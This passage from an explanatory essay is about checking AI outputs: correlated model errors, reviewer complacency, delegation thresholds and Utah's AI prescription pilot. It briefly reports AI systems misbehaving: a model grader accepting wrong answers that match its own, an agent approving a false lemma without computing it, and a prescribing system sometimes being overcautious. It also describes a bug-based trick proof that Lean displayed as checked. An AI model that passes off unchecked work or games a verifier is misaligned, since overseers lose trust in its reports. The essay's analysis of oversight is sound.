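The value of checking an answer with another company's model depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes, as with the second signature on the tax return. This is true even though such a check might seem more independent than running the first model again.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake on two public leaderboards. On one, which had 71 models and about 14,000 four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. Models from the same developer matched more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different developers, so the clerk would not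 get two independent opinions by buying two of the best models.

Shared errors also affect vendors' test results. When Kim and colleagues had one model mark other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. A buyer should ask whether a person or another model marked the vendor's test.

Voting across models can be less accurate than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, against 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. But the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, so they sometimes outvoted the models that were right.

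Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows what such a correlation costs. If each pair among $N$ sources has correlation $\rho$, averaging them reduces random variation only as much as

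$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent sources would. At 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1.

### Programs written apart that fail together

Software engineers encountered shared errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the answer that most of them give. If the versions fail independently, a wrong majority should be extremely rare.

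In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then went through a million more. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests.

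But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. At the failure rates Knight and Leveson report, independent programs would have failed together on about 126. On two tests, eight versions failed at once. The students had not copied from each other, and the shared faults appeared at both universities. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic that makes no difference, but with rounded numbers it occasionally does. Three points lie on a line if the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, and some programmers checked for only one of these. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people who work separately still make mistakes on the same parts.

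Knight and Leveson concluded that such systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but they didn't claim that voting is useless. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers, using the original specification. They had five agent systems and 23 models write the program in three languages, and 48 versions passed the first 200 tests. Across a million tests, two or more versions failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many had made the same geometric mistake. They drew the circle that passes through three points, but the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

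Majority voting still reduced failures. In a million tests, the average version failed 387 times, while the average group of three failed 131 times. The worst single version failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times.

The Colombian results seem to conflict with Ron and colleagues' because the Colombian study compared the vote with the best model, while Ron and colleagues compared it with an average program. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, 27 single versions never failed, and a vote can't improve on that. Voting protects a user who might have picked a bad system much better than one who already has a good system. If the clerk already uses the best model available, a second model is more useful for finding disagreements, which a person can then settle.

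### Checking the answer instead of the system

Other checks don't rely on a model's judgment. The clerk can add 20 percent tax to 1,200 pounds and see whether the total is 1,440, or compare the figure with the purchase order. A programmer can run the code that a model wrote. A lawyer should look up a cited case in a court database, because a model's own signals are no substitute. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that a signal based on the model's token probabilities was useful on other questions, but on citations it tended to show more confidence in wrong answers than in right ones.

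Each of these checks covers only part of what can go wrong. A cited case may exist but not support the argument, the tests may leave out the input that breaks the code, and a forged invoice can have correct arithmetic. Before relying on a check, it helps to write down what it would miss.

Checking outputs can be far cheaper than proving that the system is reliable. Suppose the company can accept one wrong payment in 5,000. By the rule of three, showing this by testing the system alone takes about 15,000 clean invoices. The clerk could instead show two easier things:

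- The system fails on at most 1 invoice in 100, which takes 300 clean invoices.
- An automatic check on every figure misses at most 1 error in 50, which takes 150 deliberately planted errors, all caught.

Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 5,000. This figure is valid only if the planted errors resemble the system's real ones, and it deserves slightly less than 95 percent confidence because either bound could be wrong. The arrangement also holds up better to change. If an update raises the system's failure rate to 1 in 20 and the check still catches 49 errors in 50, about 1 payment in 1,000 will be wrong and get through.

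### Computer-checked proof

A mathematical proof can be checked without relying on its author's record. Around 1637, Pierre de Fermat wrote that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ for any $n$ above 2. When a large prize for a proof was offered in 1908, people produced 621 wrong ones in the first year. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but two months into the checking a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles about a year to repair. His record as a mathematician was a good reason to read the proof, but the proof still needed checking.

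Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete proof of the theorem in 11 days in August 2026. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which an author has to spell out every step. Lean's kernel, a small fixed program, then checks that each step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. The finished proof has 13 million lines, far more than any person could review.

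Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that, on the last day, one agent approved a false lemma (a minor result that the proof would use) after reasoning through a case it should have computed. Another agent found a counterexample. If the error had gone unnoticed, the agents would have wasted time on the lemma, but the kernel would not have accepted a proof of it.

The team didn't rely on the agents' report that they had finished, or even on the platform's own "Proved" mark, because the platform had checked each theorem separately. They took these steps:

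1. They recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform.
2. They built the whole proof as one project, which would fail if any part was missing or if the theorem rested on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms.
3. They ran a separate tool that compared the proved statement with a reference version and sent the entire proof through the kernel again.
4. They ran a second kernel, which other programmers had written independently in another language. It accepted every declaration.

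A person still has to check that the formal statement means what people intended. For Fermat's theorem that is easy, because the statement fits on one line, which is the only line of Lean that the humans wrote. The theorems used along the way need more care, because the project proved famous results by Ribet, Mazur and others only in the special cases it needed. Its documentation warns readers not to cite them as the general theorems. In business, writing the statement may be the hardest part. To prove that a program "pays invoices correctly", someone would first have to define "correctly" for every discount, credit note and cancelled order.

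The reader also needs to know what the proof assumes. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which presents a trick proof that Lean displayed as checked. The proof used a feature that accepts the results of compiled code, and a bug made the compiled code disagree with Lean's own definition of a text operation. This produced a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. The kernel was not at fault, and a one-line command that lists a proof's axioms showed the extra assumption. Anthropic's proof rests only on the three standard axioms, so it doesn't use that feature.

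### Answers with no cheap check

Few everyday answers come with such a check. A reader can look up every clause mentioned in a summary of a 300-page contract in a few minutes, but has to read the whole contract to find out whether the summary left out an important one. Advice on whether to take a job is harder to check, because nobody will find out how the other choice would have gone. For some tasks, people can't agree on the right answer. Kim and colleagues rated 450 pairings of résumés and jobs by hand so that they could compare models with people, and they caution that such ratings are subjective.

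It often helps to divide an answer into parts that somebody can check. To test biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split them into 150 factual claims. A lawyer can ask which page of the contract supports each sentence of the summary. That catches invented clauses but not omissions, so the lawyer might also pick ten pages at random and check whether the summary leaves out anything important on them.

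After that, the remaining evidence is the system's record, any disagreement between runs, and the judgment of someone who could have done the task without the system.

### Why reviewers stop looking

Companies often make a person approve the system's output. This works only as long as the person keeps checking it, which is harder when the system has a good record. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey discussed how people rely too much on automated aids and examine them less closely as trust grows.

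If a system gets 5 percent of invoices wrong and a reviewer catches four in five of those errors, 1 percent of payments are wrong. Suppose the vendor then cuts the system's error rate to 1 percent, but the reviewer, after weeks of seeing only correct figures, stops catching errors. Then 1 percent of payments are still wrong, even though the company has paid for a better system.

Claude Code, a programming agent, originally asked all users by default to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 percent of the requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless and an attentive user would approve them too, so that figure doesn't prove carelessness. But a user who has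 stopped reading the requests will rarely notice any difference.

Users also give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. According to a summary of Anthropic's research on the site jc-aiwiki, new users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent. The interruption rate also rose, from 5 to about 9 percent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users step in more often when something looks unusual.

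The higher interruption rate suggests that many of these people still supervise, but in a different way. In an account reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic adds that some of the increase may come from users adjusting the default settings to their taste. The figures can't show whether the interruptions came at the right moments. An experienced user who watches for trouble can stop an agent that is visibly going wrong, but a wrong number in an otherwise normal session gives no such signal.

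### Advice and the willingness to say "I don't know"

A reviewer who can't tell whether a figure is right should say so. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to admit they don't know. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could always decline to answer. Some could also get advice from a language model. The researchers had chosen the model and the questions so that this advice was almost always wrong.

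In the first experiment, people without the AI declined 36 percent of the questions, and people with it declined 6 percent. In a repeat with stored AI answers, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. Over the three later experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI were right 27.5 percent of the time and people with it 9.2 percent. Yet in the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence when no money was at stake was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. People with AI answered more questions and got fewer right, so some must have missed questions they would have got right alone.

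The researchers then paid ten cents for each right answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one. When reminders of the payment appeared with every question, people with AI asked for advice 4.5 times in six instead of 5.3. They were right on 16 percent of questions instead of 11, and declined to answer 8 percent instead of 2. People without AI declined 41 percent under the same payments. In the last experiment the advice appeared without anyone asking, as in many search engines, and the results were much the same.

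These experiments don't show how people treat a system that is usually right. Following good advice is sensible, and three newer models the researchers tried were often right on five of the six questions. The questions were all about films, and little was at stake. But the clerk's reviewers face a similar situation on the invoices that matter, where the system has confidently produced a wrong figure.

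### Keeping reviewers useful

There is less evidence for remedies than for the problem. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people held accountable for accuracy relied less on an automated aid and made fewer errors caused by following it. The ten-cent payments had a similar but modest effect. A company can try this by recording who approved each payment and following up on mistakes, but reviewers also need time to do the work properly, and 30 seconds per invoice is too little.

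The company can also ask for fewer approvals. In Claude Code's auto mode, now the default on several plans, an automated review replaces most of the requests. Anthropic reports that it matched or beat manual review on every measure tested, though Anthropic was testing its own product. The idea is also sound for accounts. A program can check each figure against the purchase order and send only the mismatches to a person, so that errors are common among the items the person reviews.

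For large payments, reviewers could enter their own figure, or "don't know", before seeing the system's. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test this order, but the people in their experiments who answered without AI were much more willing to admit they didn't know, and a reviewer who answers first is also answering without AI. This takes as long as doing the work by hand, so it makes sense only for a small share of invoices.

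A company can check whether its reviewers are still paying attention by planting errors. If the system gets 1 invoice in 1,000 wrong and the company receives 2,000 a month, reviewers see about two real errors a month, too few to measure how reliably they catch them. Adding 20 wrong figures a month lets the company estimate the share they catch. If a reviewer finds 18 of the 20 in January and 11 in June, the June approvals gave much less assurance, whatever the system's record by then. The company also has to keep a list of the planted figures and correct any the reviewer missed before the payments go out.

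## How much to delegate when errors are costly

Each check takes time, and on a small enough bill it costs more than it saves. Let $p$ be the chance that the system's answer is wrong, $L$ the loss if the company acts on a wrong answer, and $C$ the cost of a check that would catch the mistake. On average a check prevents a loss of $pL$, so the clerk should skip it only if

$$pL < C,\quad\text{which means}\quad p < \frac{C}{L}.$$

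If a check costs 20 dollars and a wrong payment would lose 50,000 dollars, the clerk should skip the check only if the system fails on fewer than 1 case in 2,500. By the rule of three, supporting a failure rate that low at 95 percent confidence takes about 7,500 cases without a failure.

| Loss from one wrong payment | Skip a 20-dollar check only if failures are rarer than | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|
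| 500 dollars | 1 in 25 | 75 |
| 5,000 dollars | 1 in 250 | 750 |
| 50,000 dollars | 1 in 2,500 | 7,500 |
| 5 million dollars | 1 in 250,000 | 750,000 |

The clerk's hundred clean invoices put the failure rate below about 3 percent. That justifies skipping the check on similar invoices when a mistake would cost less than about 670 dollars. The accounting software can enforce this limit by holding every larger payment for review.

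These numbers are cautious because they use the upper bound on the failure rate. A company that only wants the lowest average cost could use the average estimate instead. With the uniform prior, the chance of failure on the next case falls below 1 in 2,500 after about 2,500 clean cases, a third as many as the upper bound requires. Using the average is reasonable for small losses that even out over a year. For large losses, the upper bound is safer because the average depends heavily on the prior, and a company may not discover that its prior was wrong until it loses the 50,000 dollars.

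Either number may be impractical. Checking 7,500 invoices costs 150,000 dollars, and a company that receives 3,000 a year would need two and a half years, by which time the vendor would almost certainly have changed the system. Reducing the loss from each mistake is usually easier. If the company holds each payment for a day and can cancel it, a mistake may cost 500 dollars instead of 50,000, and 75 clean cases are enough. A cheaper check also helps. If a program can compare the figure with the purchase order for one cent, skipping that check would make sense only if the system failed less than once in 5 million invoices, so the company should always run it.

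### Imperfect checks, permanent harm and shared failures

If a check catches a share $d$ of the errors, it prevents an average loss of $dpL$, and the clerk should skip it if $dpL < C$. With a reviewer who catches 80 percent, the break-even failure rate rises from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 2,000. A worse reviewer therefore justifies less checking, but also lets more errors through, so the clerk should consider doing the work without the system. Suppose the system fails on 1 invoice in 100, while a person working by hand takes 60 dollars' worth of time and makes a mistake on 1 in 1,000.

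| Option | Cost of labor | Average loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the system's figure unchecked | 0 | 500 | 500 dollars |
| Have a reviewer check it, catching 80% of errors | 20 | 100 | 120 dollars |
| Do the invoice by hand | 60 | 50 | 110 dollars |

Here, working by hand is slightly cheaper than using the system. If the reviewer caught 90 percent of the errors, the total cost of a checked invoice would fall to 70 dollars, and the system would be worth using.

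Average cost is a poor guide when a loss is permanent. A company with 50,000 dollars in the bank can survive many 20-dollar losses but not one 50,000-dollar loss. If each case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending the business, the chance of that happening within 10,000 cases is 63 percent. For such losses it makes more sense to limit the risk over the whole period of use. Keeping that risk below 1 percent over 10,000 cases requires a failure rate of at most about one in a million, which would take 3 million cases without a failure to show. The company will have to prevent the loss some other way, such as with a spending limit that the system can't override. The same applies to death and serious injury, since savings on other cases don't compensate the person harmed.

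The formula also leaves out failures that affect many users at once. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same model, and each makes one payment a day with a 1 in 2,500 chance of losing 50,000 dollars. Together they lose 20,000 dollars a day on average. If the failures are independent, a day with ten of them practically never happens. If they all come from a fault that affects every customer, the companies lose nothing on most days, but about once every seven years they lose 50 million dollars in a day. Each company's risk is the same in both cases, but an insurer or a regulator should worry much more about the shared fault. Vendors can limit such losses by releasing an update to a few customers first.

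### How much evidence is enough

The same record can justify one decision and not another. The philosopher Richard Rudner made this point about science in his 1953 paper *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. He argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. That depends on how bad a mistake would be, so he concluded that scientists have to make value judgments as part of their work. Rudner would want far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

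Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to people who know what is at stake. That is good advice for a vendor, which can't know whether a customer will use its system to pay for stationery or the rent. If the vendor reports 3 errors in 4,000 invoices instead of applying one standard for everybody and calling the product "reliable", each customer can decide whether that error rate is low enough.

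Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability has accepted that the probability is correct, and so has still had to decide that the evidence was strong enough. Somebody likewise decided which 4,000 invoices to test and what to count as an error. Jeffrey seems right that the user should set the standard, but Rudner's answer is a good reason to ask for the vendor's method as well as its figures.

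### Long tasks

A company may also give an agent a job that would take a person all day. METR, an organization that tests AI agents, measures a task's length by how long a person needs for it. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. This is what you would expect if a job is a long series of steps and one failed step spoils the whole. For a task of length $t$ and a 50 percent horizon of $T$,

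$$P(\text{success}) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/T}.$$

An agent that completes half of ten-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of twenty-hour tasks. It would complete 80 percent of tasks that take about three hours and 99 percent of those that take about nine minutes. To fail less than once in 2,500 tasks, as the $50,000 payment required, it would have to be limited to tasks that a person can do in 21 seconds.

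METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons. A constant failure rate would make them only about three times shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data that Ord used, the 80 percent horizon was 15 minutes and the 50 percent horizon was 59 minutes. Agents now complete much longer tasks, but a long 50 percent horizon is still weak evidence of how long a task they can complete reliably.

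Later analysts fitted a more flexible curve, $e^{-(t/s)^k}$, where $s$ sets the scale. A shape $k$ of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a lower $k$ makes success fall sooner on short tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton estimated $k$ between 0.6 and 0.9 for state-of-the-art models. The table applies these values of $k$ to an agent with a ten-hour horizon.

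| Success rate required | Constant failure rate | $k = 0.9$ | $k = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 2.8 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 1.2 hours | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 5 minutes | 31 seconds |

The bottom row is guesswork because METR had too few tasks to measure horizons confidently even at 95 percent. Its tasks were also mostly software work that a program could score, so the lengths may not apply to other jobs.

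Ord has since changed his mind and now thinks that an agent's failure rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the horizon curve can't establish this, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of failing in each hour on half of its tasks, and a 1 percent chance on the other half. The failure rate across all tasks still running drops from about 25 percent in the first hour to about 1 percent in the eleventh, because almost all the tasks left by then are easy ones, even though the rate never changes within any task.

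Repeated runs provide some evidence of this. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard and the failure rate were constant, the task length at which an agent has even odds of succeeding four times in a row would be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the ordinary horizon was only about 2.3 or 2.4 times as long as the four-run horizon. Runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so a company can gain a lot by finding out which long tasks its agent handles well.

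A long task may also be harder than the short tasks it contains. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao compared the same opening steps in a short task and in one twice as long. The models were less accurate on those steps in the longer task every time. The biggest cause seemed to be the longer lists of material in the prompt.

It therefore makes sense to divide a long job into pieces and check each one before the next begins. Under the constant-rate model, an agent with a ten-hour horizon completes a one-hour piece 93 percent of the time. If every failed piece is caught and redone, ten pieces take about 10.7 hours of work on average. Checking only at the end and starting over after each failure takes an average of 20 hours. Working in pieces does require more checks, about eleven on average instead of two.

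### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let an AI system take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Doctronic runs the system under a temporary waiver of state rules. The system can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

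A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the prescription with a national dispensing record, and a chatbot asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. The system then either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three stages of review:

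1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every decision afterward.
3. From then on, doctors review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

Under the pilot agreement, the first stage covers 250 patients in total. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead describes it as 250 renewals of each drug class, which would come to more than 2,000, since the drug list has at least nine classes.

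The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no thresholds it must meet. The Utah Department of Commerce added a general condition in April 2026, promising in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the second stage won't begin until the first has shown consistent safety. It also said that the state can change or cancel the pilot.

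### What 250 clean cases would show

Suppose each of the 250 patients requests one renewal and the doctors find nothing wrong with any decision. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1.2 percent. If 1 renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, there would still be a 78 percent chance that none of the 250 was dangerous. With the uniform prior, 250 renewals without a failure give only a 20 percent chance that the next 1,000 would all go well.

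The evidence about any one drug would be much weaker, because 250 patients spread over 190 drugs averages little more than one patient per drug. A drug that accounts for 1 request in 200 would have a 29 percent chance of not coming up at all.

If a doctor's review costs 10 dollars, 250 clean cases justify skipping it only when a harmful renewal would cost less than about 830 dollars. After 1,000 more clean cases in the second stage, that threshold rises to about 4,200 dollars, which is still low for an injury that puts someone in the hospital. The clean cases alone therefore can't justify reviewing only a small sample. The state would also need other grounds, such as having kept the riskiest drugs off the list.

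The second stage is easier to defend because a doctor still reviews everything. If the doctor looks at a 90-day renewal the next day, the patient will have taken only a tablet or two. That is soon enough to prevent a harm that builds up over weeks, but it may be too late to prevent a dangerous interaction with a new medicine.

### Why 99 percent and 91 percent measure different things

Doctronic's application for the pilot cited a study of 500 urgent-care video visits in which the system's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2 percent of cases. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these results convinced the company's founders that the system could renew prescriptions safely.

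The results from the pilot's first five months look worse. As TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports from the state's data sheet, doctors agreed with 91 percent of the renewals that the system recommended. For every 100 requests, the figures work out roughly like this:

| The system's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72 requests) | 66 | 6, wanting more information, such as lab results |
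| Pass to a doctor (28 requests) | 19 | 9, finding the system too cautious |

The two agreement rates come from different tasks and different groups of cases, so the lower one doesn't mean that the system got worse. An urgent-care clinician decides how to treat a new complaint, while a doctor who renews a blood-pressure drug has to decide whether it is still safe, which can depend on a kidney test from last month. The 99.2 percent includes all 500 visits, but the 91 percent leaves out every request that the system passed to a doctor.

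The urgent-care study and the pilot also defined agreement differently. In the urgent-care study, the system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's only 81 percent of the time, so the treatment plans must often have matched even when the diagnoses differed. In the pilot, a doctor who only wanted another lab result counted as disagreeing. The urgent-care study gave the state good evidence about urgent care but little about renewals.

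The pilot's higher figure, 97 percent, also needs care. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that a second doctor reviewed the cases where the first had asked for more information, and that in 97 percent of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. As described, only the disputed renewals got a second review, so it could raise the score but not lower it. Nobody rechecked renewals that the first doctor might have approved too easily.

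None of these percentages measures how often patients were harmed. A request for more information may be overly cautious, and two doctors can both approve a bad renewal. The reviewers judged each case on what the chatbot had gathered, so they might not notice a question it should have asked. They also worked for Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small without giving its size.

The state has some more direct evidence about safety. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between its system and the doctors above "minor-to-moderate" risk. An outside team found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary patients unlikely. The office did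 not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) listed as a concern that the plan had no independent review. The state has since started one. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first stage seven months after the launch. The agreement, last signed on October 24, 2025, was for 12 months from that date, with one possible extension of up to a year.

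### The case for the pilot and the case against it

Patients who can't renew a prescription may stop taking a drug they need. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites estimates that link missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. The pilot could prevent only a small part of those deaths. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30 percent of the problem to obstacles in getting a prescription, including the price of the drug, which a faster renewal doesn't change. But about 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment.

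The cost of checking should include this harm. Suppose that waiting for a doctor's review makes 1 patient in 200 miss doses, at an average cost of 5,000 dollars. Each review then costs 35 dollars, 10 for the doctor and 25 for the harm from missed doses. If a harmful renewal costs 100,000 dollars, the state could accept one in about 2,900 renewals instead of one in 10,000.

Doctors' renewals aren't perfect either. The office points out that a busy practice may send requests to a covering clinician who gives each one only limited review, and that pharmacists in most states can issue some refills based on the dispensing record alone. Officials add in *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, that the pilot's reviewers agreed with the system about as often as with each other. A regulator that compares the system with an ideal doctor may therefore leave patients with a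 worse service.

The office concedes that this comparison is limited. An emergency doctor without the patient's history can at least examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. The chatbot has neither advantage, and past lab results and blood-pressure readings matter most for long-term conditions.

Doctors' groups object mainly to removing the review. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. The American College of Physicians (2026) argues that agreement rates alone don't show the system is safe to use independently. It wants independent, peer-reviewed studies of whether the system misses important problems, and warns that reviewers may come to trust the recommendations too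 much.

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, thinks Utah's pilot of autonomous AI prescription renewals deserves serious analysis. But she is concerned that patients would lose a useful contact with their doctor, since an expiring prescription often leads to a checkup (Stanford Health Policy, *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*).

She also worried about who pays for mistakes. Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of 200 dollars or six months of fees. If that cap had held, a company that considered only its own costs could have saved money by skipping a 10-dollar review even if 1 renewal in 20 caused harm. The decision rule protects patients only if whoever applies it counts the patient's loss. In May the state's policy office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and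 lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The state's slides list clearer liability terms among the pilot's changes.

The same office proposed treating the drugs according to their risk. It wanted flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, taken off the list. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it proposed asking about bleeding before every refill and having a doctor take over if any answer was yes. It also proposed a medical visit at about day 90 for these drugs. This is better than applying one standard to all 190 drugs, because a mistake with a blood thinner can do far more harm than one with a vitamin.

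On the published evidence, the state was right to continue the pilot and to keep it in the first stage. The Vindicator's *Is AI the right prescription?* (2026) reported in July that the company expected to fully automate refills soon. Before that happens, the state should publish the number of cases, set a pass mark for each group of drugs, and have outside doctors review a random sample of the approved renewals as well as the disputed ones.

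### Widening delegation in stages

A company can delegate invoice payments to an AI system in a similar way. Suppose checking a payment costs 20 dollars and a wrong payment loses 5,000 dollars, or 500 if the company reverses it the same day.

1. *A person checks every figure before the payment goes out.* If waiting for the check costs 20 dollars in late fees and lost discounts, 75 clean cases are enough to move on.
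2. *The system pays, and a person checks every payment the same day.* The company stays at this stage until it has 750 clean cases in all, the number needed for a 5,000-dollar loss.
3. *The system pays, and a person checks a random tenth of the payments.* Any invoice above a fixed limit, or unlike those in the record, still goes to a person first.

Each kind of invoice should move through the stages separately. Domestic invoices might reach the third stage in a few months while credit notes remain in the first. If a check finds an error, the clerk should keep counting it even after the vendor has fixed the fault.

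The company should write down its conditions for going back before it needs them, since it will be tempted to excuse errors once it depends on the savings. These would be reasonable:

- After one error above a set amount, that kind of invoice returns to the first stage until someone has found the cause.
- After two or more errors in a month's sample, a person checks every payment of that kind again.
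- After a change to the model, the instructions or the tools, full checking resumes until the system has passed a new test.
- If reviewers start missing planted errors, the company stops counting their approvals as evidence.

The company can calculate in advance how often a trigger of two errors would go off. If it checks a sample of 100 from 1,000 invoices each month, a system that fails at the acceptable rate of 1 in 250 would set off the trigger about once in 16 months. If the failure rate rose to 4 percent, the trigger would have a 91 percent chance of going off in the first month. If the rate rose to 1 percent, the trigger would go off in about one month in four, so the company should also add up the errors over longer periods.

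Returning the work to staff also requires enough people who can do it. A reviewer who checks 100 invoices a month can't suddenly check 1,000, and staff who haven't processed a credit note in two years may have forgotten how. The company could keep enough trained staff to take the work back, or accept that payments will be late while it investigates. It should choose before it reaches the third stage, and tell its suppliers if it decides to accept late payments.
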